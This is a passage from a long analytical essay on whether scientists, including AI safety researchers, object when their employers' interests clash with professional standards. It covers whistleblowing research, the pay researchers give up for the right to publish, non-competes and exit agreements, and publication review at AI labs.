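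They then read four dilemmas and chose between two lawful responses to each. In one, based on a scandal at the oil company Texaco, senior executives regularly make racist remarks and have laughed off mild attempts to stop them. The company's lawyer can talk to them without a record, warn them of the risks and suggest that they keep such behavior private. Or she can send them a formal note saying that she will have to tell the board if nothing changes.

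Both groups would have raised the matter, but those who saw themselves mainly as lawyers tended to choose responses like the formal note, while those who saw themselves mainly as employees preferred responses like the private talk. The difference matters because after a private talk the executives could agree to be discreet and go on as before, while a note leaves a record and gives them a reason to change. The chemist has a similar choice between a quiet word with her manager and a memo that the research director has to answer.

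This result is partly a test of consistency, since Gunz and Gunz wrote one response to fit each identity. People who had just called themselves employees could be expected to choose the response written for employees. The predictors of each identity are more informative. Lawyers were more likely to see themselves as employees if they spent more time on work outside their profession, such as general management, or if they feared that the company would outsource their work. Gunz and Gunz do not claim that management work or insecurity caused this, and lawyers who already think like managers may well seek out management work. But if insecurity does have this effect, a scientist without an exit option might come to see herself as more of an employee and less of a scientist.

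### Conflict that does not lead to an objection

People can object to a conflict between profession and employer only if they notice it. Studies of several occupations have found that employed professionals seldom report organizational-professional conflict, and Gunz and Gunz were surprised to find the same among company lawyers. They suggest that the lawyers may have reconciled their obligations well, or may have thought so much like managers that they missed the conflict. Managers may also have kept awkward matters away from them. A low score for conflict, like the lack of strain in La Porte's laboratory, therefore does not show that professional standards prevailed.

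More committed professionals seem to notice more conflict with their employers. Shafer, Park and Liao (2002), in *Professionalism, organizational‐professional conflict and work outcomes*, surveyed certified management accountants, who mostly do accounting inside organizations rather than auditing them from outside. Those who were more dedicated to the profession, and those who thought professionals should have more autonomy, perceived more conflict. People who perceived more conflict were less committed to their employer, less satisfied and more inclined to leave.

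So a committed professional might respond to a conflict by looking for another job. Her employer would then lose the person most likely to object, and might never learn why. But the dissatisfaction may also come first, since a disgruntled accountant may be quicker to see her employer as unprofessional. In Cooper's averages, which cover many occupations, people with more professional commitment are somewhat less likely to want to leave, so leaving over a conflict is probably not their usual response.

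Others stay and say nothing. Subrahmaniam Tangirala and Rangaraj Ramanujam surveyed 850 nurses in 30 departments of large Midwestern hospitals, and 72 percent replied, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Managing employee silence* (2008). This study is closer to conduct than the written dilemmas, because it concerned nurses' silence about problems at their own workplace. Nurses who were more attached to their profession kept silent less often. Tangirala's *Individual, group, and leader influences on employee communication in high-reliability contexts* reports that professional commitment reduced silence more where the workgroup as a whole thought it was treated fairly.

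Some nurses tried to deal with problems in small ways because they were afraid to speak up. They were also more likely to keep silent when their supervisor had high status. Companies that put an eminent scientist in charge of a laboratory to give researchers a sympathetic boss may therefore make them less willing to object. *Employee silence in healthcare* treats the silence of highly dedicated health professionals as a basic puzzle for managers, and attributes the disappointing results of programs to make people speak up to an unsupportive culture. If this applies to laboratories, whether a devoted chemist objects may depend on who the research director is.

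### Loyalty to the employer as a reason to object

An employee may also object because she cares about the company and wants it to fix the problem. Researchers call this employee a "reformer" and contrast her with the "organization man", whose loyalty keeps him quiet. In *Organizational Commitment and Whistle-Blowing* (1994), Somers and Casal tested both ideas on 613 management accountants. Neither held at every level of commitment. Accountants who were moderately committed to their employer were the most willing to report wrongdoing, while those with very little or a great deal of commitment were less willing.

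This may be because people who don't care about the company have little reason to take a risk for it, while people devoted to it may not believe it has done wrong. The curve resembles Gouldner's finding at Co-op College that influence over policy was greatest among moderate locals and lower among extreme ones. If both results hold for scientists, laboratory managers who want to hear objections should prefer staff who are moderately committed to the company.

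An inverted U could also explain why other studies found no relation. A correlation measures only straight-line relations, so it can be near zero when the people in the middle differ from those at both ends. Taylor and Curtis report that two earlier studies expected reporting to increase with commitment to the employer but found no significant relation. One was a survey of students about reporting to outsiders. The other was *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005), the main meta-analysis of the subject, which combined 26 samples totaling 18,781 people.

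Vadera, Aguilera and Caza also conclude, in *Making Sense of Whistle-Blowing's Antecedents*, that studies of attachment to the employer have given inconsistent results. The best support for the idea that whistleblowers are committed reformers comes from people who had reported something. Brewer and Selden analyzed a 1992 survey of American federal employees and found that whistleblowers were concerned for the public interest and expressed high commitment to their jobs. They also felt unusually secure in those jobs, which may have made reporting easier. Because the survey covered only current employees, it missed whistleblowers who had resigned or lost their jobs, and who would probably have given less contented answers.

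Loyalty probably has a clearer effect on where people take a complaint. Vadera and colleagues found that long-serving employees tend to report inside the organization and newcomers outside it, though several studies found no difference. Newcomers may not know the internal channels or may have less invested in the organization. A loyal safety researcher who finds a fault in a model might readily tell her research director but be unwilling to tell anyone at another lab, which would leave the rest of her field uninformed.

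### What people say they would do and what they have done

Most of these results concern imaginary cases, in which people risk nothing by objecting. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found that characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to intended reporting than to actual reporting. The correlation of .37 among auditors therefore probably overestimates how well professional commitment predicts what they would do in practice.

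In Rothwell and Baldwin's study of police officers and civilian employees in Georgia, which Vadera and colleagues review, a friendly team climate among the officers helped to explain who was willing to report misconduct, but not how often people had reported it. A questionnaire about intentions alone would have overstated how well the climate explained actual reporting.

Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, compared intended and actual reporting in a survey of 1,416 employees of private companies in China, Germany and Russia. Nearly a fifth had suspected a serious economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, at their current company. Oelrich asked these people whether they had reported it, and asked everyone else whether they would report such a crime if they suspected one.

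The average score was 2.70 for real cases and 3.35 for imagined ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. People who had faced a real decision scored 5 if they had reported their suspicion and 1 if they had kept quiet, so their average implies that about 43 percent had reported. Much the same factors mattered in both groups, but fear of retaliation appeared to matter about four times as much in real cases. Some of that difference may come from the scoring, since real cases could only score 1 or 5, and it disappeared in one of Oelrich's alternative analyses.

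Oelrich thinks intentions are a reasonable guide to which factors matter, though not to how much they matter. That is a fair reading of the data, but the survey did not measure professional commitment. Commitment may predict action as well as fear does, or it may mainly predict which answers people are proud to give on a questionnaire.

The evidence is stronger for people's view of their job. Vadera and colleagues found consistent evidence that people who regard reporting as part of their role are more likely to do it. Treviño and Victor found the same for reporting on colleagues, in both people's inclination to report and their actual reports. A company could apply this finding without changing anyone's loyalties by stating in its safety researchers' job descriptions that they must report certain results. But an instruction from the employer may not have the same effect as a conviction the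 employee already holds.

Most of this research concerns misconduct, although the survey of nurses also covered ordinary disagreements and weak procedures. Scientists' disagreements with their employers often involve no misconduct. Unlike an auditor who signs off on unfinished work, the packaging firm's managers have broken no rule, and reasonable chemists could disagree about how soon to publish. Taylor and Curtis found that seriousness and personal responsibility mattered most, and both are harder to judge in such a case. People may not report even a clear danger. In a study that Vadera and colleagues cite, employees who saw safety problems were less likely to report them than employees who saw mismanagement, sexual harassment or certain violations of the law.

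### How to test this with AI researchers

A good study of AI safety researchers would start before any dispute, ideally when they join a lab. An outside team would measure their commitment to the field and to the lab, their contact with outside researchers, their chances of finding comparable work elsewhere, and whether they think raising concerns is part of their job. The team would also give them a few written dilemmas and later compare their answers with what they actually did.

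Every few months, the team would ask researchers in confidence whether they had seen the lab handling a result badly by the standards of their field and, if so, whom they told, whether they put it in writing and what happened next. It would keep questioning people who left. It would be best to compare researchers who had read the same evidence, such as the test results for one model before its release. Otherwise, researchers with stronger professional commitment might seem more willing to object only because they notice more problems. Experts without ties to the lab could judge how serious the evidence was, without knowing who had objected.

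Nobody can assign commitment at random, but labs could use a lottery to give some researchers several weeks a year to work with people outside the lab. If the winners later objected more often than the losers to the same kinds of evidence, outside contact would be the likely cause.

The study would have to be large. Suppose that, of the researchers who see a problem, 40 percent of the less committed half and 55 percent of the more committed half put an objection in writing. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual .05 significance level, the team would need, in each half, about

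*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (.40 × .60 + .55 × .45) ÷ (.55 − .40)² ≈ 170

The study would need 340 researchers who have seen a problem. If only a fifth of researchers see one, as in Oelrich's survey, the team would have to follow about 1,700. Several labs would probably need to take part, or the study would have to run for years. The team would have to keep individual answers from the labs, because a manager could use them to identify the employees most likely to object and dismiss them.

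## What researchers give up to publish, and whether they can leave

A scientist who could easily get a comparable job has less reason to fear retaliation, which seemed to matter a lot in Oelrich's real cases. But she can also use that bargaining power to get other things, such as a higher salary or permission to publish. Job offers show how some scientists choose between these two, because employers differ in both pay and publication rules.

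### Biologists with several job offers

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (1999) examined whether employers that let scientists publish pay them less. He expected two opposing effects. Scientists who enjoy taking part in open science should accept lower pay for it, as other people do for a safe or pleasant job. But scientists who keep up with their field hear of discoveries sooner, which may make the firm's research more productive. If the firm shares that gain with them, their pay should be higher.

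The economist Heidi Williams sets out the model in a lecture on the study. In the notation of Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, slightly simplified, it is

wage = γβ₀ + γ(φβ − α) × S

where S is 1 if the firm allows open science and 0 if it does not. The scientist's ability is γ, and β₀ is what each unit of ability is worth to a firm without open science. Open science adds β to that, and the scientist receives a share φ of the addition. Finally, α is how much she values open science herself. Pay is lower at the open firm if α is larger than φβ.

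Differences in ability can hide this. Suppose that firms which allow publication always offer a given person 20 percent less than firms which forbid it. A strong biologist gets three offers from open firms and one from a secretive firm, while a weaker one gets one offer from an open firm and three from secretive firms:

| | Average offer, publication allowed | Average offer, publication forbidden | Difference |
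|---|---|---|---|
| Strong biologist | $72,000 | $90,000 | −20% |
| Weaker biologist | $48,000 | $60,000 | −20% |
| All eight offers | $66,000 | $67,500 | −2% |

Taken alone, the bottom row misleadingly suggests that publishing costs scientists almost nothing. Controlling for education would not correct this, since everyone here has a doctorate. Economists sometimes follow people who change jobs, but those people may have been badly suited to the old job or have learned new skills. Stern instead compared job offers that the same person held at the same time.

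Between June 1998 and June 1999 he surveyed 107 biologists, most of them finishing postdoctoral positions. Sixty-six had more than one research job offer, for a total of 166 offers with an average salary of a little over $60,000. When he pooled the offers, pay was about 3 percent higher where the employer allowed publication, a difference that chance could easily explain. When he compared the offers each biologist received, those that allowed publication paid about 24 percent less (.27 lower on a logarithmic scale; e^−.27 ≈ .76). On this estimate, a biologist offered $80,000 by a firm that barred publication would be offered about $61,000 by one that allowed it.

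The working paper rounds the difference to 25 percent. The 2004 published version of *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* reaches the same conclusion, but its abstract gives no percentage. Williams, who lectured on the published version, reports that the result has the "wrong" sign without the within-person comparison.

The size of the effect, 25 percent, is much less certain than its direction. Stern had usable salary data for 123 offers, and more than nine in ten allowed publication, so the estimate depends on about a dozen that forbade it. The pay difference was smaller, and only marginally significant, when he left out university jobs. Employers that forbade publication may also have paid more for reasons the survey missed, such as longer hours, although he controlled for stock options, promotion prospects and the type of employer.

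Another of his measures draws on more offers. The biologists rated how strongly each employer encouraged publication, and outside universities the jobs with the strongest incentives paid about 20 percent less than those with the weakest. Of the 53 biologists who ranked their offers, 16 (30 percent) said that the best-paid job also gave them the most freedom to choose projects. This strengthens the evidence only slightly, because chance alone would produce about 40 percent with two or three offers each.

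Pay varied even more between people than between employers. A biologist at the 75th percentile could earn nearly 40 percent more than the median biologist for the same kind of job. She could therefore take the pay cut at a firm that allowed publication and still earn slightly more than a median biologist at a firm that didn't. In a preliminary calculation, Stern found that biologists who attracted higher offers were somewhat more likely to accept a job that allowed publication (a correlation of .24). Scientists with more bargaining power seem to use some of it to get jobs where they can publish.

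Their employers benefit too. If scientists accept 20 percent less and salaries make up two-thirds of the research budget, a firm can hire nearly 15 percent more scientists for the same money. This gives a company a commercial reason to allow papers in general, but it gives the packaging firm much less reason to allow the one paper that would embarrass it. A clause in a job offer doesn't settle what happens when a particular paper reaches publication review.

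Part of the pay gap between academic and industrial scientists reflects differences in the people and the work they do, rather than the price of academic freedom. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016) reports that academic scientists earned 28 percent less than industrial ones, but that the gap shrank to 13 percent after allowing for personal characteristics and scientists' choice of sector. It also found that the wage an academic could expect in industry was higher for those who spent more time on development and lower for those who spent more on research.

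### Scientists who would give up publishing for nothing

Stern estimated an average, but scientists vary widely. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering about to look for work. Some would not give up publishing at virtually any price. But of those most likely to seek research jobs in industry, more than a third would have given it up without any extra pay.

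Roach and Sauermann's method is clearest in an earlier study, *The Price of Silence* (2011). They asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary each would accept at firms that differed only in their publication rules. The difference between these salaries is the person's price for not publishing. It was higher for scientists who cared more about publishing and lower for those who cared more about money. A few seemed to regard publishing as a burden, and an employer that wanted papers from them might have to pay them more.

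This makes Stern's result puzzling. Fewer than a tenth of the offers in his sample forbade publication. If a third of industry-bound scientists don't mind such a ban, secretive firms could fill their jobs from this group without paying a premium.

Ability is probably the best explanation. In the 2014 survey, people who considered themselves very able, or who had trained at leading universities, wanted more pay to give up publishing. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Sauermann and Roach (2011) found that abler scientists expected higher salaries whether or not the firm allowed publishing. So a firm that allows publishing still has to pay its best scientists well, but a secretive firm would have to pay them even more. Stern recruited partly from postdocs at four research institutions and analyzed only people with several offers, so his sample may have been unusually able.

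Stern observed real job offers, but very few of them forbade publication. Sauermann and Roach had a large sample, but their respondents had nothing at stake when they named a figure, and students who have never had to withhold a paper may not know how much they would mind.

The packaging firm could therefore keep its results secret without silencing anyone who wants to publish, by hiring chemists who don't mind a ban. But few of these chemists would want to report a faulty test to the rest of the field, and they might also be less able, since ability is linked to wanting to publish.

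### Openness for its own sake and for a career

Some scientists want to publish to advance knowledge, while others want recognition, research funding or a better job. Roach and Sauermann found that people who valued publications mainly for their job prospects asked for less extra pay to give them up than people who valued them as a way to advance science, even when publishing was equally important to both. This makes sense because extra pay can replace the income a paper would have brought, but not the chance to show other chemists that their test is wrong.

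Suppose the packaging firm offers its chemist a bonus and her name on a patent instead of letting her publish the paper. That may satisfy her if she wanted the paper for her career, especially if future employers value patents, but it won't if she wanted chemists elsewhere to stop using the test. Scientists who want to publish to inform others in their field tend to be harder to satisfy with such offers, and their professional commitment is more likely to influence what they say.

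Ambition can make a scientist more independent, though, because a chemist who publishes to improve her career prospects also makes it easier for herself to leave. The extended abstract of *The Price of Silence* warns employers that such scientists may accept lower pay today and then demand more, or leave. A scientist who cares only about the knowledge might be content to publish in an obscure journal, which would inform her field but give her less bargaining power.

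Companies can also pay scientists in advance for the right to overrule them. Williams describes a model by Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein, in which universities let scientists choose their own research strategy and companies do not. A company then has to pay

wage = best alternative wage + chance of disagreement × cost of following the company's choice

Suppose a scientist could earn $100,000 in a job where she had full control, and would need an extra $50,000 to put up with constantly working on a strategy she thought was wrong. If she expects to disagree with the company 40 percent of the time, it must offer her $120,000. She agrees to this before she knows what the disagreements will be about. If one turns out to concern public safety, her manager can fairly say that her salary already compensates her for letting the company decide, and she would lose $20,000 a year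 by leaving.

### The job market for AI researchers

The best-known AI researchers have had great bargaining power. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A year later Google lost Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on its Gemini models, and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, within one week (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Senior researchers can also leave to start companies, although this does not always end their ties to their former employer. MediaPost's *DeepMind Chief Scientist Leaves To Start A Company Google Will Invest In* (2026) describes one such company, which Google would help to finance.

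These cases are weak evidence about safety researchers, because Shazeer and Jumper were famous for building systems that competitors would like to have. A safety researcher who makes models follow instructions more reliably has similar skills, which any lab could use. One who designs tests that may delay a release has fewer companies to choose from. She can look for work at evaluators, universities and government institutes, but Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialized evaluators have only a few hundred full-time jobs. Many people could find jobs in that market one at a time, but it could hardly absorb a whole department from a large lab, and an evaluator would be unlikely to match the value of a lab employee's shares.

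Moving to another lab is usually easier financially, but it gives a researcher little independence unless the new employer handles the disputed question differently. A researcher who thinks her lab is releasing models too quickly, for example, gains little by joining a competitor that releases them just as quickly.

### Google DeepMind's non-competes

A researcher with an offer from a rival may have to wait to take it, because a non-compete clause bars a departing employee from working for competitors for a certain period. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reported that some senior researchers faced a year of "garden leave", during which they were paid but could not take another job. According to HR Grapevine (2025), the length of the paid period depended on seniority and the importance of the person's work, particularly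 to Gemini.

An AI researcher who sits out a year under a non-compete returns to a field that has moved on, even if the year is on full salary, which would be generous in most occupations. One former DeepMind employee asked who would want to hire someone who could not start for a year. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director then at Microsoft, wrote that staff contacted him every week "in despair" over how to escape, though as a competitor he might have wanted to hire them. Google replied that its contracts were in line with the market and that it used non-competes selectively to protect legitimate interests.

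A non-compete weakens a researcher's threat to join a rival more than her threat to quit. If she quits, Google loses her work and has to keep paying her, but she can't take her knowledge straight to OpenAI. Someone who wants to leave research for a while, or to write about what worries her, might welcome the money. But by the time she can join an outside safety group, what she knows about DeepMind's unreleased models may be a year out of date.

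Equally good researchers at the same company can have very different options for leaving, depending on where they work. British courts can enforce a non-compete agreement if it is reasonable, while California does not enforce them and in 2023 extended its ban to agreements made elsewhere. TechRepublic reported that some researchers in Britain were considering a move to California for this reason.

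### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's exit agreements put at risk money that employees had already earned. Much of the pay at an AI lab is equity, a stake in the company that "vests", or becomes the employee's own, in stages. If a researcher receives equity worth $2 million that vests evenly over four years and leaves after two, she would normally keep the vested $1 million and lose the rest. The prospect of losing the unvested half already gives her a reason to stay, and under OpenAI's agreements she could lose the vested half as well.

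In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention the agreement itself. Those who refused risked losing all their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign. He wrote that the equity was about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then reported that company documents containing such provisions carried his signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It removed the promise not to criticize the company from its standard departure papers and released people who had already made that promise, unless the company had promised the same in return.

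OpenAI never took anyone's equity, but the threat to cancel it may still have worked by getting people to sign and keep quiet. The company could also put pressure on former employees by excluding them from share sales. Employees of a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a sale, so a former employee who is excluded may own valuable shares she can't sell. CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI had changed its rules for these sales to treat current and former employees alike.

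Former OpenAI researchers can now generally criticize the company without risking what they have earned, but they still have to keep its secrets. A former researcher can say she considers a model dangerous but may be unable to publish the test results that convinced her. California's SB 53 overrides confidentiality agreements only for the reports it covers, which do not include papers written for other researchers.

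A similar dispute arose at Google DeepMind in late 2026. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Washington Post, contracts in Britain barred some employees from publicly criticizing the company for life. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had left in October over Google's military work, ignored the ban, and colleagues then found the same clause in their own contracts. Google said it did not apply the restriction to former employees and removed the lifetime part from new contracts. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, credits Liguori with helping to force the change.

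Employees want Google to amend the old contracts too. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reports that one employee argued the clause serves "to basically intimidate people" even if no court would enforce it. British law protects some disclosures in the public interest, but a researcher would have to work out in advance whether hers qualified. Management's assurance has some value, but later managers could withdraw it more easily than they could rewrite a signed contract.

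### Who can credibly threaten to leave

A researcher's threat to quit can change an employer's decision only if the employer believes she would leave and considers losing her worse than giving way. Many researchers meet only one of these conditions. A junior evaluator with savings and an offer from a nonprofit may be ready to leave, but her managers could replace her or even be relieved. Managers would want to keep a senior engineer whose departure would delay the next model, but they may not believe he would give up several million dollars of unvested equity.

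Researchers can probably threaten to leave most credibly when they are well known, work on commercially important systems, have already sold some of their equity and live where non-competes do not bind them. Some safety researchers are in this position, especially those whose methods the company uses to train its models. A published record also helps. A researcher in London on an old DeepMind contract, with most of her work unpublished and a visa that depends on her job, is in a much weaker position even if she is equally committed to her field.

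A researcher who could threaten to quit may not be willing to do it. She can ask for only so much before her employer prefers to lose her, and if she has just negotiated a large raise, she may have little bargaining power left when a dangerous result comes up. She also has to act before the decision is made. *Why I left Google DeepMind* is a researcher's account of resigning only after Google had signed a Pentagon contract he had warned against, when his departure could no longer affect the terms.

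Researchers who could not threaten to leave individually may be able to bargain together. In May 2026, workers at DeepMind asked Google to recognize two unions, the CWU and Unite, in a bid that would cover about 1,000 staff tied to the London office. Fortune (2026) reported that they also wanted Google to restore a commitment it adopted after staff protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a military AI program. A company can replace one evaluator fairly easily, but replacing several hundred researchers at once would be much harder, even if none of them had another offer.

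## Which findings employers allow researchers to publish

A company that lets its scientists publish still reviews each paper and can approve, change, delay or refuse it. This publication review largely determines whether a scientist can state her view to the rest of her field. Outsiders seldom see these reviews, and most of what they know about them at the AI labs comes from disputes in which employees talked to reporters.

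### How publication review works

Google's procedure in 2020 is unusually well documented, because the Reuters journalists Dave and Dastin obtained descriptions of internal webpages and correspondence. Their reporting and the public statements of Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, suggest roughly this sequence:

1. Before researchers start on a topic that Google considers sensitive, they consult its legal, policy and public relations teams.
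2. When they have a draft, they submit it for internal review, which Dean said they must do two weeks before a conference's deadline.
3. Reviewers check the draft for problems such as disclosed trade secrets. Sensitive topics get a further round of scrutiny.
4. The reviewers ask for changes and the authors revise. For one paper this took more than 100 emails.
5. The company approves or refuses the paper, though a senior manager may still intervene shortly before publication.

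Referees from other institutions judge the paper separately, for the conference or journal. They normally see only the version the company has let through.

Companies justify reviewing papers before publication by citing trade secrets, security, legal risk, quality and reputation, and any of these can be a good reason. A paper may reveal a training method that took years to develop. One that explains how to defeat a safeguard could help criminals until the company fixes the flaw. A careless sentence about privacy law could be cited in a lawsuit. Colleagues may also catch an embarrassing error before publication, and journalists may mistake a result about an experimental system for one about a product.

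One paper can raise several of these concerns, which makes the real reason for a delay hard to identify. The packaging chemist's managers can truthfully say that her measurements would help competitors, without mentioning that customers would learn about the softening agent. But there are ways to tell the reasons apart. A security delay should end when the company has fixed the fault. A company protecting a trade secret should be as ready to delay a flattering paper as an unflattering one that reveals the same method. If a paper is poor quality, outside referees should be able to recognize that. If a company delays only the unflattering papers, it is probably protecting its reputation.

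### Google's sensitive topics

Three employees said Google added the consultation on sensitive topics in June 2020. The dozens of topics included China, the oil industry, COVID-19, insurance, self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services. According to an internal page, even projects that looked harmless increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. That is plausible for a company of Google's size, but the list also covered much of what the public would most want Google's researchers to examine.

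Dave and Dastin found at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to present its technology negatively. One case involved a paper on recommendation systems like the one that chooses YouTube videos. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that they need not hide from the real challenges. The authors then removed every reference to Google products. Their draft had expressed concern that such systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarization. The published paper says they can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content".

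The two statements are compatible, since a recommendation system can do either depending on how engineers build it. Readers of the published version would still not know that the authors had wanted to emphasize the dangers. This kind of editing is harder to detect than a refusal, because the paper appears and counts toward the company's record of openness. In another paper, according to one source, the authors softened a remark about Google Translate's mistakes at reviewers' request.

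Four staff researchers at Google, including senior scientist Margaret Mitchell, thought the company was starting to interfere with important studies of harm. Mitchell said that blocking suitable research for reasons unrelated to good peer review would create "a serious problem of censorship". Google declined to comment on the Reuters report, but its website said its scientists had "substantial" freedom.

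### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

Mitchell and Timnit Gebru led a team at Google on the ethics of AI. Gebru left the company in December 2020 after a dispute over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper she had written with several Google colleagues and Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington. The paper described the risks of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, including that they would disadvantage marginalized groups.

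According to Vice, Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on October 7 and Google approved it a day later. Dean said, according to Columbia Journalism Review's summary, that Google received the paper only a day before the conference deadline and that the authors submitted it without waiting for feedback. A group of Google employees used data from internal reviews to dispute Dean's two-week rule for reviews.

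Dean also objected to the paper's content. In a statement quoted by Information Age, he said that it had "important gaps" and left out findings on making models more efficient, which would reduce their environmental impact, and recent work on reducing their bias. He thought that describing risks without explaining how to reduce them "misses the mark".

Both sides agree that Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper, but they disagree about whether she resigned or was dismissed. She complained that feedback on her research had come through a confidential document and the human resources department. She also wrote to an internal email list, accusing Google of paying lip service to diversity. According to Fortune (2020), she said her managers called the message "inconsistent with the duties of a manager" and dismissed her immediately. Dean told staff that she had offered to resign and Google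 had accepted. Dave and Dastin could not establish whether the paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review.

A conference referee could have made the same criticisms of the paper as Dean, but would normally have asked the authors to add the missing research rather than withdraw the paper. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* notes that the paper appeared in the proceedings of a 2021 conference. Outside referees evidently considered it good enough, although the authors may have improved it in the meantime.

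A company can forbid its own employees to publish, but it has no such authority over an outside co-author. Bender, a professor who had written part of the paper, gave a copy of the draft to MIT Technology Review (2020) while both Gebru and Google were declining to say more, so the public could learn what the dispute was about.

Outside researchers also put some pressure on Google. More than 1,400 of its employees and 1,900 other people signed a letter of protest within days. Some computer scientists began refusing to review papers by Google's AI researchers until the company changed its position on Gebru, according to VentureBeat (2020). Google contributed more papers to AI conferences than any other organization, and the conferences depended on volunteer reviewers, so the company needed outside researchers' cooperation. But the boycott would have hurt Google's researchers before it hurt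 Google, because their careers depended on the papers. Dean said the company was working to improve its review process, but he had also defended the decision about Gebru's paper.

### Embargoes at Google DeepMind

In 2020 Google worried mostly about the public image of its technology. By 2025, after chatbots had become a major business, it also had valuable methods to protect. *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report, based on interviews with seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing. Researchers now needed several approvals, and the company could hold back strategically sensitive papers on generative AI for six months.

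A six-month embargo like DeepMind's is a fairly mild way to protect a trade secret. Competitors eventually learn the method, though DeepMind may have a better one by then. The delay hurts the author more if another laboratory publishes the same idea during those six months.

Secrecy does not explain why DeepMind reportedly stopped some other papers. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* relays that researchers could not publish comparisons that made Gemini look worse than its competitors. Test scores reveal little about how engineers built a model, and customers could run many of the same tests. DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, in some cases to avoid appearing hostile. Companies may therefore avoid criticizing each other for diplomatic reasons, in which case even competition between them would not expose every fault.

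Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. It did not deny that the rules had changed. The papers in question were unpublished, so outsiders could not check whether the comparisons DeepMind had stopped were sound.

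One would expect researchers who highly value publishing to leave, and some told the Financial Times that they had. Nolan reports figures from Zeki, a data company that tracks research and engineering staff through public information. DeepMind hired about 12 of these staff for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have contributed. Current and former staff mentioned other causes, such as more generous offers from competitors, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public. The ratio was also exceptionally high to begin with, so its fall is weak evidence of how much the rules harmed DeepMind.

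Meta made a similar change at its Fundamental AI Research laboratory. Papers from the laboratory would now need additional review, according to Huang and Weinberg's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*. A spokesperson quoted in heise online's *FAIR* said, "we have not prevented researchers from publishing." Both reports can be true, because a review can discourage or delay papers without refusing any.

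### Economic research at OpenAI

The dispute at OpenAI was about research on how AI affects work, where a finding could be awkward for the company without revealing anything technical. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher there, left in September 2025. His farewell message described a tension between doing rigorous research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to WIRED reporting summarized in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). At least one other member of the team had left. Anonymous sources said that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing findings on economic harm, such as lost jobs, and preferred positive ones. The team had recently reported that AI saved the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

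OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said the company had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the team studied both benefits and possible disruption. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects. But he argued that a company that puts AI into the world is more than a research institution, and so is "expected to take agency for the outcomes".

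Kwon's argument resembles Dean's complaint about Gebru's paper. Both executives seemed to think that company researchers who describe a harm should also show what the company is doing about it. That requirement is reasonable for a corporate report, but it is stricter than what a university economist would face. OpenAI could take a long time to publish a finding about lost jobs if it had to have a remedy first.

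The reporting does not identify a finding that OpenAI refused to publish, so the accusation of self-censorship is difficult to assess. The team's place in the company gives some reason for concern. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a former political adviser known for damage control. An executive who manages the company's relations with governments has an interest in how its economists describe unemployment.

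Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, gave a less sinister explanation for similar constraints when he left in 2024. He said OpenAI was so prominent, and so many people reviewed its output from different angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he considered important. A paper can go unpublished without anyone deciding to suppress it if several reviewers each have one objection and nobody is responsible for getting it published. Cunningham moved to the evaluator METR, where he can still study AI, though presumably without OpenAI's internal data.

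### The review rules in 2026

The main AI labs' publication-review policies are hard to find in public. More is available about how employees can report wrongdoing. The AI Whistleblower Initiative credited Anthropic with publishing its whistleblowing policy, which only OpenAI had done before. It found that Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published nothing on the subject or only fragments.

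A whistleblowing policy mainly helps people who suspect misconduct, and a scientist whose paper is stuck in review usually doesn't suspect any. But AIWI's approach to these policies could also be applied to review rules. It treats publishing a policy as the first step, followed by having the policy evaluated and showing that it works. Showing that it works would be the most informative step, because a lab could publish a good review policy and still refuse most of the papers that mattered.

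### Fewer papers from companies

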